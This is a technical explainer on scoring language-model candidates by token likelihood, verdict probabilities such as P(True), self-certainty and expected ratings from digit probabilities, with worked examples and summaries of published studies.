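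Overconfidence seems to depend less on wording than the ranking does. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* rephrased the request for five models that got under 30% of a hard test right. All five remained overconfident, and for four of them the measured overconfidence changed by less than 0.10.

Averaging repeated ratings reduces sampling noise. If the ratings vary independently, four calls halve the noise and sixteen reduce it to a quarter. If token probabilities are available, a single call is enough to compute such an average from the probabilities of the rating digits. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reduce the effect of its wording, so the repeated calls should also vary the wording.

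## Scoring a candidate by its own probability or by the probability of a verdict

Candidate likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the candidate's own tokens. It requires the least computation of any token score because the model already computes it while writing the candidate. Verdict probability is the probability that the model gives a reply such as "Yes" when a second request asks it whether the candidate is correct.

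### Multiplying and averaging token probabilities

Each token of a candidate has a probability that depends on the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. For a candidate $y$ with $n$ tokens, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The product of hundreds of probabilities is too small for a computer to store reliably, so programs add logarithms instead, which keeps the candidates in the same order:

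$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Both forms favor short candidates, because every further token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Compare a candidate of three tokens, each with probability 0.5, with a candidate of six tokens, each with probability 0.6:

| | Three tokens at 0.5 | Six tokens at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| Sum of logarithms | −2.08 | −3.06 |
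| Mean logarithm | −0.69 | −0.51 |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The short candidate has the higher likelihood, although every token of the long one is more probable. Dividing the sum of logarithms by the number of tokens reverses the order. The exponential of that mean is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the usual length-normalized likelihood:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

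Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by this value, so it ranks candidates identically if lower perplexity counts as better. Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens because harder programming problems need longer answers, and a sum would partly measure the length of the program.

Averaging token probabilities can rank a wrong reasoning step above a correct one, because most tokens in a step have little to do with whether it is right. Suppose a step has 50 tokens and one of them, a digit, is wrong. The model gave that digit a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.98, so the geometric mean is 0.95. A second step of the same length has the right digit, at 0.9, but also two unusual words at 0.3 each, with the remaining tokens at 0.98. Its geometric mean is 0.93, so the wrong step scores higher because its wording is more predictable. Scoring each step by its lowest token probability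 would put these two in the right order, but it would also give a correct step a low score for a single rare word. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared 34 confidence scores for models that read images and text, many of which differ only in how they combine token probabilities. The scores worked better for choosing among answers when the models had been told to answer briefly.

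Length can also distort an average in the opposite direction. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, sampled 64 solutions per math problem from Llama 3.1 8B. Longer solutions tended to have better perplexity, as did outputs that never reached an answer. Such outputs often repeat themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict.

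Teacher forcing computes the likelihood of a text that the model wrote earlier or never wrote. The program runs the model once on the prompt followed by the text and, at each position, reads the probability of the text's next token. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) needed this method in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* because people had already marked the errors in a fixed set of responses, and the marks would not have matched new ones. The prompt has to be the original one, since Kim and Kang's results show how much the likelihood of a fixed answer depends on the text before it.

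### Expected wording and correct answers

Likelihood measures how expected a particular wording is, so an answer that can be phrased in many ways has its probability split among them. Suppose a model is asked for 952 − 55 and puts 0.60 on answers that mean 897, spread evenly over six phrasings, and 0.15 on the bare number "887". Each correct phrasing has a likelihood of 0.10, so "887" scores higher than any of them, although the model would answer 897 four times as often when sampled. Length normalization does not fix this, because the lower scores come from the number of phrasings.

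Some of the 46 scores that Agnimo and colleagues tested are meant to keep differences in wording from counting as uncertainty about meaning. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Claim-conditioned probability accounts for whether the alternatives to each token would change the meaning, so a likely synonym does not count against the claim.

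Common mistakes are a different problem, because a wrong answer that many people write also gets a high probability from the model. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, using TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. For PaLM-2 Large, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.40, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Length explained part of this, since normalizing for it raised AUROC to 0.50. For GPT-3, normalizing raised AUROC only from 0.41 to 0.42.

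Another group of scores in Agnimo and colleagues' comparison uses pointwise mutual information, $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$, which subtracts the log-likelihood the answer would have without the question. This removes the advantage an answer gets from using a phrase that is common everywhere. It can't help much against a mistake that is common as a reply to the particular question, because the question raises the probability of that mistake.

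On ordinary questions, likelihood does carry some information. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.65 in mathematics, 0.59 in reading comprehension and 0.55 in both general knowledge and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. In three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, Agnimo and colleagues found that such scores were often only weakly linked to unsupported statements, and that the best score on one task was frequently not the best on another.

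### From two logits to a verdict

For P(True), Kadavath and colleagues have the model answer a question and then place the question and the answer in a new prompt. With the subtraction filled in, it reads:

```
Question: What is 952 − 55?
Proposed Answer: 897
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The prompt stops where the verdict would begin. The model processes it once without generating any text, and the program reads the probabilities of the two options. P(True) is the probability of option (A).

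Scoring a candidate by the probability of a verdict should, in principle, remove the penalty for unusual wording, because "897" and "The answer is 897" deserve the same verdict. Models still have difficulty judging their own work. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers sampled from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, for judges of every size. They suggest that a model's own samples may be near the limit of what it can tell apart, or that it may be overconfident about them.

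The calculation needs only two logits. If "Yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "No" has 0.5, then

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} = 0.82$$

This is a softmax over two tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total probability of "Yes" and "No" gives the same result. If "Yes" has 0.41, "No" has 0.09, and other tokens have the remaining half, the normalized score is 0.41/0.50, again 0.82. The score would also be 0.82 if "Yes" had 0.0041 and "No" had 0.0009, but then the model would almost certainly have written something else, and the verdict means little. The total probability of the two labels is therefore worth recording next to the score.

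*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) skips the normalization because the other listed tokens had negligible probability. When one label has nearly all the probability, the scores cluster near 1. Logit gaps of 12 and 15 give 0.999994 and 0.9999997, which both become 1.000 when rounded to three decimals. Liu and Zhao discuss this saturation in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026). The logit gap, or log odds, produces the same ranking and keeps such candidates distinct.

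### Finding the verdict among the tokens

The labels should be single tokens if possible. Kadavath and colleagues got better calibration when the model chose among lettered options than when it had to write out the whole answer, and they expected single-token labels to be part of the reason. The probability of a longer label has to be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, as for a candidate. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), the label SUPPORTS has three tokens and REFUTES has two. Occasionally the most probable first token belonged to one label while the other label was more probable as a whole.

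Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front, so a one-word verdict can take several forms. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.30, "yes" has 0.25 and "No" has 0.40. Counting only the capitalized forms gives a score of 0.43, a rejection, while counting all three gives 0.58. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up all the versions of each label before normalizing. If the accepted versions of "Yes" have a total probability of $a$ and those of "No" a total of $b$, the score is $a/(a+b)$, here 0.55/0.95. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses the same method. Gulati and Wunder found that 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary would pass a simple check for the prefix "no", including words like "north". Counting these words as "No" hardly changed AUROC in their data, presumably because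 the model gives them almost no probability after a yes-or-no question.

Commercial services often return only the few most probable tokens, so a label may be missing. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3, the service listed five tokens, and versions of one letter could fill several of those places. Researchers handle missing labels differently. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) drops a reply if neither "True" nor "False" is listed. *MoVa* (2025), which has models label texts for moral values, gives the chosen label a probability of 1 if the opposite label is not among the top 20 tokens.

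A score of exactly 1 creates ties. A missing token cannot be more probable than the last one listed, so we can use that probability as an upper bound instead. If "Yes" has 0.80 and the fifth and last entry has 0.03, then "No" has at most 0.03 and the normalized score lies between 0.96 and 1. With 20 entries, the last probability is usually so small that the range hardly matters. If both labels are missing, this bound does not limit their ratio, and the prompt probably needs changing.

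The verdict may also come later in the reply, because reasoning models write a long passage first and other models put formatting before the answer. In one of Smith and Ferrie's tests, GLM-4.6V-Flash and a reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B each answered every question and judged their own answers, and a program kept the answer with the higher P(True). On the visual math test MathVista, reading P(True) from the first token gave 71.4% accuracy, the same as GLM alone. Searching the reply for the "True" or "False" token raised accuracy to 83.8%, compared with 81.7% for Qwen alone.

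The search does not always help. When Smith and Ferrie paired GLM with the version of Qwen that does not reason first, searching gave 76.1% accuracy and reading the first token gave 81.8%. But 81.8% is also Qwen's own accuracy, and they note that P(True) sometimes did well by inadvertently avoiding GLM's answers. The higher score is therefore weak evidence of how well either model judged itself.

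Reasoning before the verdict causes another problem, which finding the right token will not fix. *System1-Arena* (2026) reads the labels of the model GPT-OSS after its reasoning, when the conclusion has usually already appeared in the text. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes such a verdict token as transcribing a decision the model has already made in prose. In a related attempt with a forced single-letter verdict, the other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, which correspond to probabilities below one in 20 billion. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text.

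Written as a formula, the probability that would be useful is an average over everything the model might have reasoned:

$$p(\text{Yes} \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{Yes} \mid x, r)$$

A single run gives only the last factor, for one piece of reasoning $r$. If seven of ten runs conclude "Yes" and three conclude "No", the average probability of "Yes" is about 0.7, but each run gives a probability close to 1 or 0. Estimating the average takes several runs, so the score no longer takes little compute.

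### Worked examples and other answers in the prompt

In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones well even without examples in the prompt, but it was typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples of judged answers mainly improved the calibration. The researchers used up to 20 examples from the same kind of task. They also used a fixed prompt with six examples (three true and three false) covering trivia, arithmetic and filling in a blank, which was the first such prompt they tried and was not tuned.

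They also showed the model some of its other answers before asking about one of them. For a question about the third president of the United States, the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas", two of which are Thomas Jefferson, and then asks whether James Monroe is right. This clearly improved the verdicts on tasks with short answers, but helped less on code and grade-school math problems, where each answer is long. A plausible reason is that finding the most common short answer is easy, whereas comparing five long solutions line by line is harder.

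Ren and colleagues did not find a consistent benefit from showing a model the other candidates. On TruthfulQA, doing so lowered the AUROC of PaLM-2's verdicts from 0.74 to 0.69. A popular misconception may well appear several times among the samples, which makes the model more likely to judge it correct.

Results for verdicts vary so widely that their general quality is hard to judge. Smith and Ferrie count versions of P(True) among the best of their 34 scores, yet using it to choose among a group of older models did 8.6% worse on science questions than always using the best single model. Wang and colleagues report average AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 for P(True), but they class it with methods that do not use the model's internal state, so they may have scored the written reply rather than its probability. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports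 0.52 and 0.48 on two sets of questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improves with model size, so a failure in such a small model is not very surprising.

Even a carefully read verdict probability misses some of the information in the model's activations. Gulati and Wunder compared it with a probe trained on the activations at the same position, for three open models on two sets of math problems. If a person could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe's ranking would catch more of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. Unlike the verdict probability, the probe needs training, which requires labeled answers. Its AUROC also fell when they trained it on one set of problems and used it on the other.

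### Open answers as multiple choice

In 2023, Ren and colleagues systematically tried to replace the likelihood of a whole answer with the probability of a single token. Kadavath and colleagues had already shown that models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so Ren's group sought to turn open questions into multiple-choice ones.

The model first answers the question four times, and the program removes duplicates. In Sample and Select, the program labels the remaining answers A, B, C and so on, prompts the model to choose the correct one, and compares the probabilities of the letters. Sample and Eval, which is P(True) under another name, prompts the model to judge one answer at a time and takes the probability of "Yes".

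Letter probabilities work well for comparing answers to the same question but poorly for comparing answers across questions. If two of the four answers are right, they share the probability, and each may get less than 0.5 even though the model is confident in both. If all four are wrong, they still share all the probability, so a wrong answer can get a high score. To handle the second case, Ren and colleagues added "none of the above" to the list and used its probability as a measure of uncertainty. Their hybrid method picks an answer by letter and then scores it by its "Yes" probability. One version also subtracts the probability of "none of the above" from that score.

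In the table, accuracy is the share of questions for which the method picked a correct answer or a good summary. AUROC measures how well the score separated right picks from wrong ones across questions. TL;DR is a set of Reddit posts to summarize.

| Score | TruthfulQA, PaLM-2 Large | TruthfulQA, GPT-3 | TL;DR, PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 48.2%, 0.40 | 67.2%, 0.41 | 65.8%, 0.50 |
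| Length-normalized likelihood | 52.8%, 0.50 | 67.2%, 0.42 | 69.4%, 0.53 |
| Sample and Select | 58.3%, 0.53 | 72.2%, 0.48 | 70.2%, 0.47 |
| Sample and Select, scored by "none of the above" | 58.1%, 0.73 | not available | 70.8%, 0.50 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.1%, 0.74 | 67.8%, 0.48 | 68.7%, 0.52 |
| Sample and Eval, other answers shown | 59.0%, 0.69 | 68.5%, 0.51 | 70.2%, 0.55 |
| Hybrid | 58.3%, 0.74 | 72.2%, 0.52 | 70.7%, 0.52 |
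| Hybrid with "none of the above" | 58.1%, 0.75 | not available | 70.8%, 0.52 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation beats likelihood, and the difference is large for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA. The rest of the table gives that conclusion much less support. GPT-3's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.48, better than its likelihoods but no better than guessing. On the summaries, no method scored far above chance, and plain length-normalized likelihood did about as well as the verdicts. With 1,000 summaries, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the differences in that column could be luck. The reward model used to label summaries as good or bad agreed with human ratings only 71% of the time, which also pulls every AUROC toward 0.5.

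The verdict prompt for TruthfulQA asks whether the answer is factual, informative, unbiased and safe. The correct reply for a true but uninformative answer is therefore "No", even though a label for truth alone would be "Yes".

Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one of the answers with "none of the above" made their models less accurate and less well calibrated. Their largest model was biased against choosing this option, even with examples in the prompt. Such a bias may not have mattered for Ren and colleagues, who found the option helpful, because they only compared its probability across questions and never needed the model to choose it. A model can give the option too little probability on every question and still rank the questions in the same order.

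The order of the options made little difference to PaLM-2's results on TruthfulQA with Sample and Select. Averaging over every possible order raised accuracy from 58.3% to 58.9% and left AUROC about the same, so Ren and colleagues kept the default order to save computation.

### Self-certainty

Candidate likelihood uses one probability at each position, that of the token the model wrote. Kang and colleagues proposed a score called self-certainty that uses all of them:

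$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\bigl(V\, p_{ij}\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. If all tokens are equally probable, every $V p_{ij}$ equals 1 and the score is 0. The score rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The score is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from a uniform one.

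Putting the softmax into the formula makes it easier to see what the score responds to. At a single position it becomes

$$C = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k} - \bar z - \log V$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. When one token dominates, the first term is close to that token's logit, so self-certainty is roughly the height of the top logit above the average one, minus a constant. It does not matter which token the program then picks. An improbable token leaves the score at its own position unchanged and can lower it only later, if the model becomes less sure how to continue.

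Self-certainty also gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including the many thousands that the model would practically never write. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, self-certainty is 2.08. If the last three probabilities change to 0.028, 0.001 and 0.001, it rises to 2.97, although the most probable token still has probability 0.97. It isn't obvious why the probabilities of such unlikely tokens should indicate a correct answer, so the support for using the score comes from experiments.

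In those experiments, Kang and colleagues used self-certainty to choose among solutions sampled from Llama 3.1 8B. With 64 solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, taking the first usable answer gave 49.1% accuracy, and taking the solution with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7%. Perplexity did well with few samples, but on a newer set of math problems it stopped improving after about 16, while self-certainty kept improving up to 64. Self-certainty was also nearly independent of solution length. On programming tasks, where two correct programs rarely match and voting is impossible, choosing by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models they tried.

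Where answers can be compared, a plain majority vote did better, scoring 63.4% on the same MATH problems. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They rank the $N$ solutions by self-certainty and give the solution at rank $r$ a vote of $(N - r + 1)^p$ for its answer. With $p = 0$ this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a very large $p$ only the top solution counts. The best setting they report, $p = 1.2$, scored 64.1%, 0.7 points above the majority vote, but it gave no improvement on GSM8K.

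Choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest average self-certainty worked badly. Accuracy was 46.9% with 8 samples and fell to 32.9% with 64. More samples mean more odd answers that occur only once, and one of them is likely to have an unusually high score. All these methods were also far less accurate than an oracle that picks a correct solution whenever there is one among the samples.

*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies self-certainty to single reasoning steps and reports that this method matched or beat majority voting in several settings with similar compute. Computing self-certainty exactly requires the whole probability distribution at every token position, so a service that lists only the top 20 tokens does not provide enough information.

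### What can still change the score

All of these scores have no sampling noise when the weights, prompt and candidate are fixed. Gulati and Wunder recomputed their stored verdict probabilities and got exactly the same values. Their program first checks the model files, tokenizer and prompt, and stops if any differ from the original run. Small numerical differences can remain on shared hardware, because the order in which a machine adds numbers affects the last digits.

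Even small changes to the prompt can change the score, such as replacing "correct" with "factual and informative", swapping the labels or adding an example. Smith and Ferrie found that prompt wording could determine whether choosing by confidence did better or worse than the best single model.

Sampling noise also returns when the prompt contains sampled text, because the probability of a verdict changes with the reasoning or the list of brainstormed answers that comes before it. In Sample and Select, an answer can lose half its score because the model happened to produce a second correct one.

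Temperature can also change the scores if the program reads the probabilities after applying it. A temperature of $T$ divides every logit by $T$. At 0.5, the logits of 2.0 and 0.5 from the earlier example become 4.0 and 1.0, and the verdict probability rises from 0.82 to 0.95. Candidates keep their order when the verdict is between two labels, but their order by likelihood may change, because each token position has its own distribution and temperature affects some far more than others.

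## Averaging over the probabilities of the rating digits

An expected rating starts with the same request as a written one: the model gets a candidate and a scale. At the position where the number belongs, the program reads the probability of every rating on the scale, not just the one the model writes. It then takes the mean of the ratings, weighting each by its probability. For a scale from 1 to $K$, where $p(r)$ is the probability of the token for rating $r$,

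$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{K} r\,p(r)}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} p(r)}$$

The denominator corrects for any probability on tokens that are not ratings. Suppose two candidates have these probabilities:

| | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 7.20 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.50 |

Greedy decoding would print 7 for both candidates. The means differ because most of A's remaining probability lies above 7 and most of B's lies below it. If the program sampled one rating for each candidate, A would get the higher rating 52.5% of the time and B 10.5%, with a tie in the other 37%.

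The calculation treats the points on the scale as evenly spaced, so a drop from 7 to 3 counts four times as much as a drop from 7 to 6, but a model may not use the scale that way.

### The mean against the most likely rating

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean rating with the most likely rating, using GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges. The test data were answer pairs with known human preferences from RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which all the human judges agreed). A method earned 1 point for picking the preferred answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the wrong answer. This is the scoring rule behind AUROC, applied only to answers to the same prompt.

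The judges rated each answer separately, rated both in one reply, or named the better one, each time with and without a short explanation first. Counting RewardBench's four categories separately, this makes 120 comparisons, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of them. The comparisons share judges and questions, so they are far from independent. When the judges rated each answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 9, their accuracy on RewardBench was:

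| Judge | No explanation: most likely rating | No explanation: mean | After explanation: most likely rating | After explanation: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. When the models rated without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs and Llama's on 35%. Within those ties, the mean picked the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking GPT-4o's ties should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. On pairs without a tie, the two methods were almost equally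 accurate.

A finer scale does not give the most likely rating the same advantage. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose to 20%, because the probability is concentrated on multiples of five, as written ratings are. Llama's tie rate fell, but only to 24%. The finer scale did not improve the mean's accuracy either, which stayed at 79.3% for Llama and fell to 86.7% for GPT-4o.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried giving more weight to the low end of the distribution. Subtracting a penalty for probability below the mean raised accuracy slightly, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. A harsher rule scores each candidate by the 1st percentile of its distribution. In the example above, this rule gives A a 3 and B a 5, which reverses their order. The rule was more accurate than using the most likely rating but less accurate than using the mean.

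### Reasoning before the rating

Asking the models for an explanation before the rating narrowed the distributions. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation on the nine-point scale fell from 0.82 to 0.31 points for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.48 for Llama. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to the model losing its initial uncertainty once its explanation settles on one judgment. In their account, the rating probabilities then mostly repeat that judgment, as the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" do after a reasoning text.

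The explanation therefore reduced the mean's accuracy more than the most likely rating's. Dropping it raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the mean and 1.4 for the most likely rating across the four judges in the table. On RewardBench's mathematics and programming problems, Llama's mean ratings were also more accurate without an explanation (81.9%) than with one (70.2%).

Reasoning still helped the three smaller judges when they chose the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, Prometheus was right 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without, which is below the 50% expected from chance. On RewardBench, Llama was right 74.2% of the time with an explanation and 68.6% without. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers in one prompt requires a more capable judge, so small models gain more from the reasoning than they lose from the narrower distribution.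 GPT-4o did better without an explanation on RewardBench, but slightly worse on MT-Bench.

These explanations were short, and the study used one prompt per setting and tested no models trained to reason at length. Narrowing the spread of probability over the ratings is harmless when the reasoning is right. A model that recalculates 952 − 55 before rating a step should end up more certain, and its most likely rating should then be correct.

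### What the top rating discards

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *TrustJudge* that taking only the most probable rating loses information, as it does for candidates A and B above. They prove that two answers can have the same most probable rating but different mean ratings.

The mean also discards information, since an answer with all its probability on 4 gets the same mean as one with half on 3 and half on 5. The proof doesn't show whether the discarded information is related to quality, which only experiments can settle.

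Wang, Song and colleagues measured how often a judge's separate ratings of two answers conflicted with its own direct comparison of them. Compared with written ratings on a five-point scale, TrustJudge, which averages over a 100-point scale, reduced the conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop comes from breaking ties. Equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would remove half of these conflicts.

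Mathematics was an exception, with conflicts over three smaller judges averaging 19.4% with written ratings and 19.6% with the mean. Averaging brought large gains on RewardBench's mathematics and programming problems, but the two studies measure different things, since a judge can agree with its own comparison and still be wrong. Averaging also can't make up for a poor judge. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, averaging reduced conflicts from 58.8% to 49.3%, still far more than the 29.7% for the ordinary Llama's written ratings.

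Wang, Song and colleagues also tested a mean that isn't divided by the total probability of the rating tokens, following an earlier method called G-Eval. If 10% of the probability lies on tokens that are not ratings, this turns a mean of 4.0 into 3.6, which penalizes the candidate for a formatting problem. This version produced slightly more conflicts for all four main judges. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 15.8%, compared with 14.9% when the mean was divided.

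Implementing TrustJudge's formula as printed distorts the scores, because it applies the exponential function to probabilities, although the description mentions logits. Ratings with zero probability then still receive weight. On a five-point scale, an answer with probability 0.9 on 4 and 0.1 on 5 gets a score of 3.25 instead of 4.1. Dividing the probabilities by their sum avoids the problem.

### Good order, poor scores

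The extra decimals in an expected rating such as 7.20 help mainly with ranking. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied three models that judge answers about images, using 5,717 answers that people had rated from 1 to 5. They trained a predictor on the log-probabilities of the five ratings instead of averaging the probabilities, and used conformal prediction, which turns past errors on labeled examples into an interval meant to contain the human score 90% of the time.

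The scores from the judge LLaVA-Critic correlated more strongly with human scores on questions about charts than on any of the other 13 tasks, at 0.51. But the average interval for these questions was 3.08 points wide, out of a possible 4. An interval from 1.9 to 5 is almost useless for judging the quality of a single answer, although the scores do help show which answers are better.

Over all tasks, LLaVA-Critic's average scores are also in the right order, but bad answers score far too high. Answers that people rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 received average scores of about 2.7, 3.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.3. Even an excellent judge's average scores would span a somewhat narrower range than the human ratings, because each answer had only one human rating and some of the 1s were probably too harsh.

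The paper's title is too sweeping, because LLaVA-Critic could both rank and score on a set of image captions rated by several people. Its correlation there was 0.91, and its average interval was only 0.68 points wide. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the clearer task and the better human ratings.

They also found that very narrow distributions can still be informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 0.99 of the probability on one rating in 83% of cases, but its intervals were the narrowest of the three judges'. When distributions are this narrow, expected ratings may differ only in the second or third decimal, so a program should not round them before ranking.

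Ratings that are too high or too low overall matter most when a fixed threshold decides the outcome. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) applied 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule to 189 interviews and compared the results with a depression questionnaire. Typical setups of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had nearly the same AUROC, 0.81 and 0.80. But at the questionnaire's usual threshold, the Qwen setup would flag 24 out of 100 people and the Mistral setup 80, while about 30 met the threshold by their own answers.

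### Reading the right digits

On a scale from 1 to 10, a program that reads only the first token of a rating can count a 10 as a 1. Some tokenizers have a single token for "10", while others split it into "1" and "0". Suppose a model with the second kind of tokenizer puts a probability of 0.5 on "9", 0.3 on "8" and 0.2 on "1", and always continues the "1" with a "0". The correct mean is 8.9, but counting the "1" as a rating of 1 gives 7.1, and this score falls further as the model puts more probability on 10.

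Lin handled this problem for totals from 0 to 24 by multiplying each number's probability by the chance that the next token is not another digit. The probability of 1 then excludes cases where the model goes on to write a number such as 12. The probability of 12 is the probability of "1", times the probability of "2" after it, times the chance that no third digit follows. This method requires running the model on each possible first digit. A commercial service that lists alternatives only for the text the model wrote does not provide the probabilities that follow other first digits. Single-digit scales, such as 0 to 9 or 1 to 9, avoid the problem.

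If the model writes an explanation first, the program also has to find the rating among other numbers. Kumar and colleagues searched backward for the last digit. They checked 100 replies per judge by hand, and the method had worked in all of them, but it would fail on "8 out of 10". Wang, Zhang and Choi looked for a prescribed phrase such as "Rating A:" where the format had one, and otherwise used the last position where ratings together had more than half the probability. If there was no such position, they assigned the lowest rating, 1. In a search over candidates, that default could discard a good one because of a formatting error, so it is safer to mark the score as missing and ask the model again.

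With an open model, the program can write the start of the reply, such as "Score:", and then read the probabilities of the next token. Lin did this and, as with verdicts, added up the probabilities of the different versions of each label and recorded the total for all the labels.

When a service lists only the most probable tokens, some rating digits can be missing. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini rate 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4 and received the five most probable tokens for each position. In one of their examples, "3" had a probability of 0.9968, "2" had 0.0032 and "4" had 0.00005, while the fourth and fifth tokens were a space and the word "three". They counted the missing "1" as zero, which was safe because it could be no more probable than the last listed token, whose probability was only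 about three in a billion.

Missing tokens matter more on long scales. A list of 20 tokens omits at least 80 of the ratings on TrustJudge's 100-point scale. The unlisted probability limits the possible error. If the listed ratings hold 0.95 of the probability and have a mean of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, the true mean lies between 0.95 × 80 = 76 and 76 + 0.05 × 100 = 81.

Asking the model to write out the whole distribution works less well than taking it from the token probabilities. When Thelwall and Yang asked for a percentage for each of the four ratings, more than half of the replies for health and life science articles were exactly 10, 20, 40 and 30. When the model gave those same articles a single rating, over 90% of its ratings were 3s. Averages calculated from the written percentages correlated much less well with a measure of research quality than ordinary written ratings did,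 while averages calculated from token probabilities correlated slightly better than the ordinary ratings.

Their results also show that an expected rating from a commercial service can vary even when the written rating does not. Five identical requests about one article all produced a 3, but the probability of a 4 ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and the expected rating from 3.08 to 3.18. If the expected ratings of two candidates differ by less than 0.1, their order could change from one call to the next.

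### From judging others to judging oneself

In all these studies, models rated texts by other models or by people. The mean is calculated the same way when a model rates its own work, so it will still separate most candidates whose written ratings tie, and the faults in reading digits will still occur. RewardBench resembles a choice among a model's own candidates in that both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

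In a search, the mean may not break ties correctly as often as it did on RewardBench. People had checked that one answer in each RewardBench pair was better, whereas several attempts by one model may all contain the same mistake. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's own samples may be near the limit of what it can tell apart, which also suggests a smaller gain. The prompts in these studies mostly asked about general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, while a search usually requires judging whether a step is correct.

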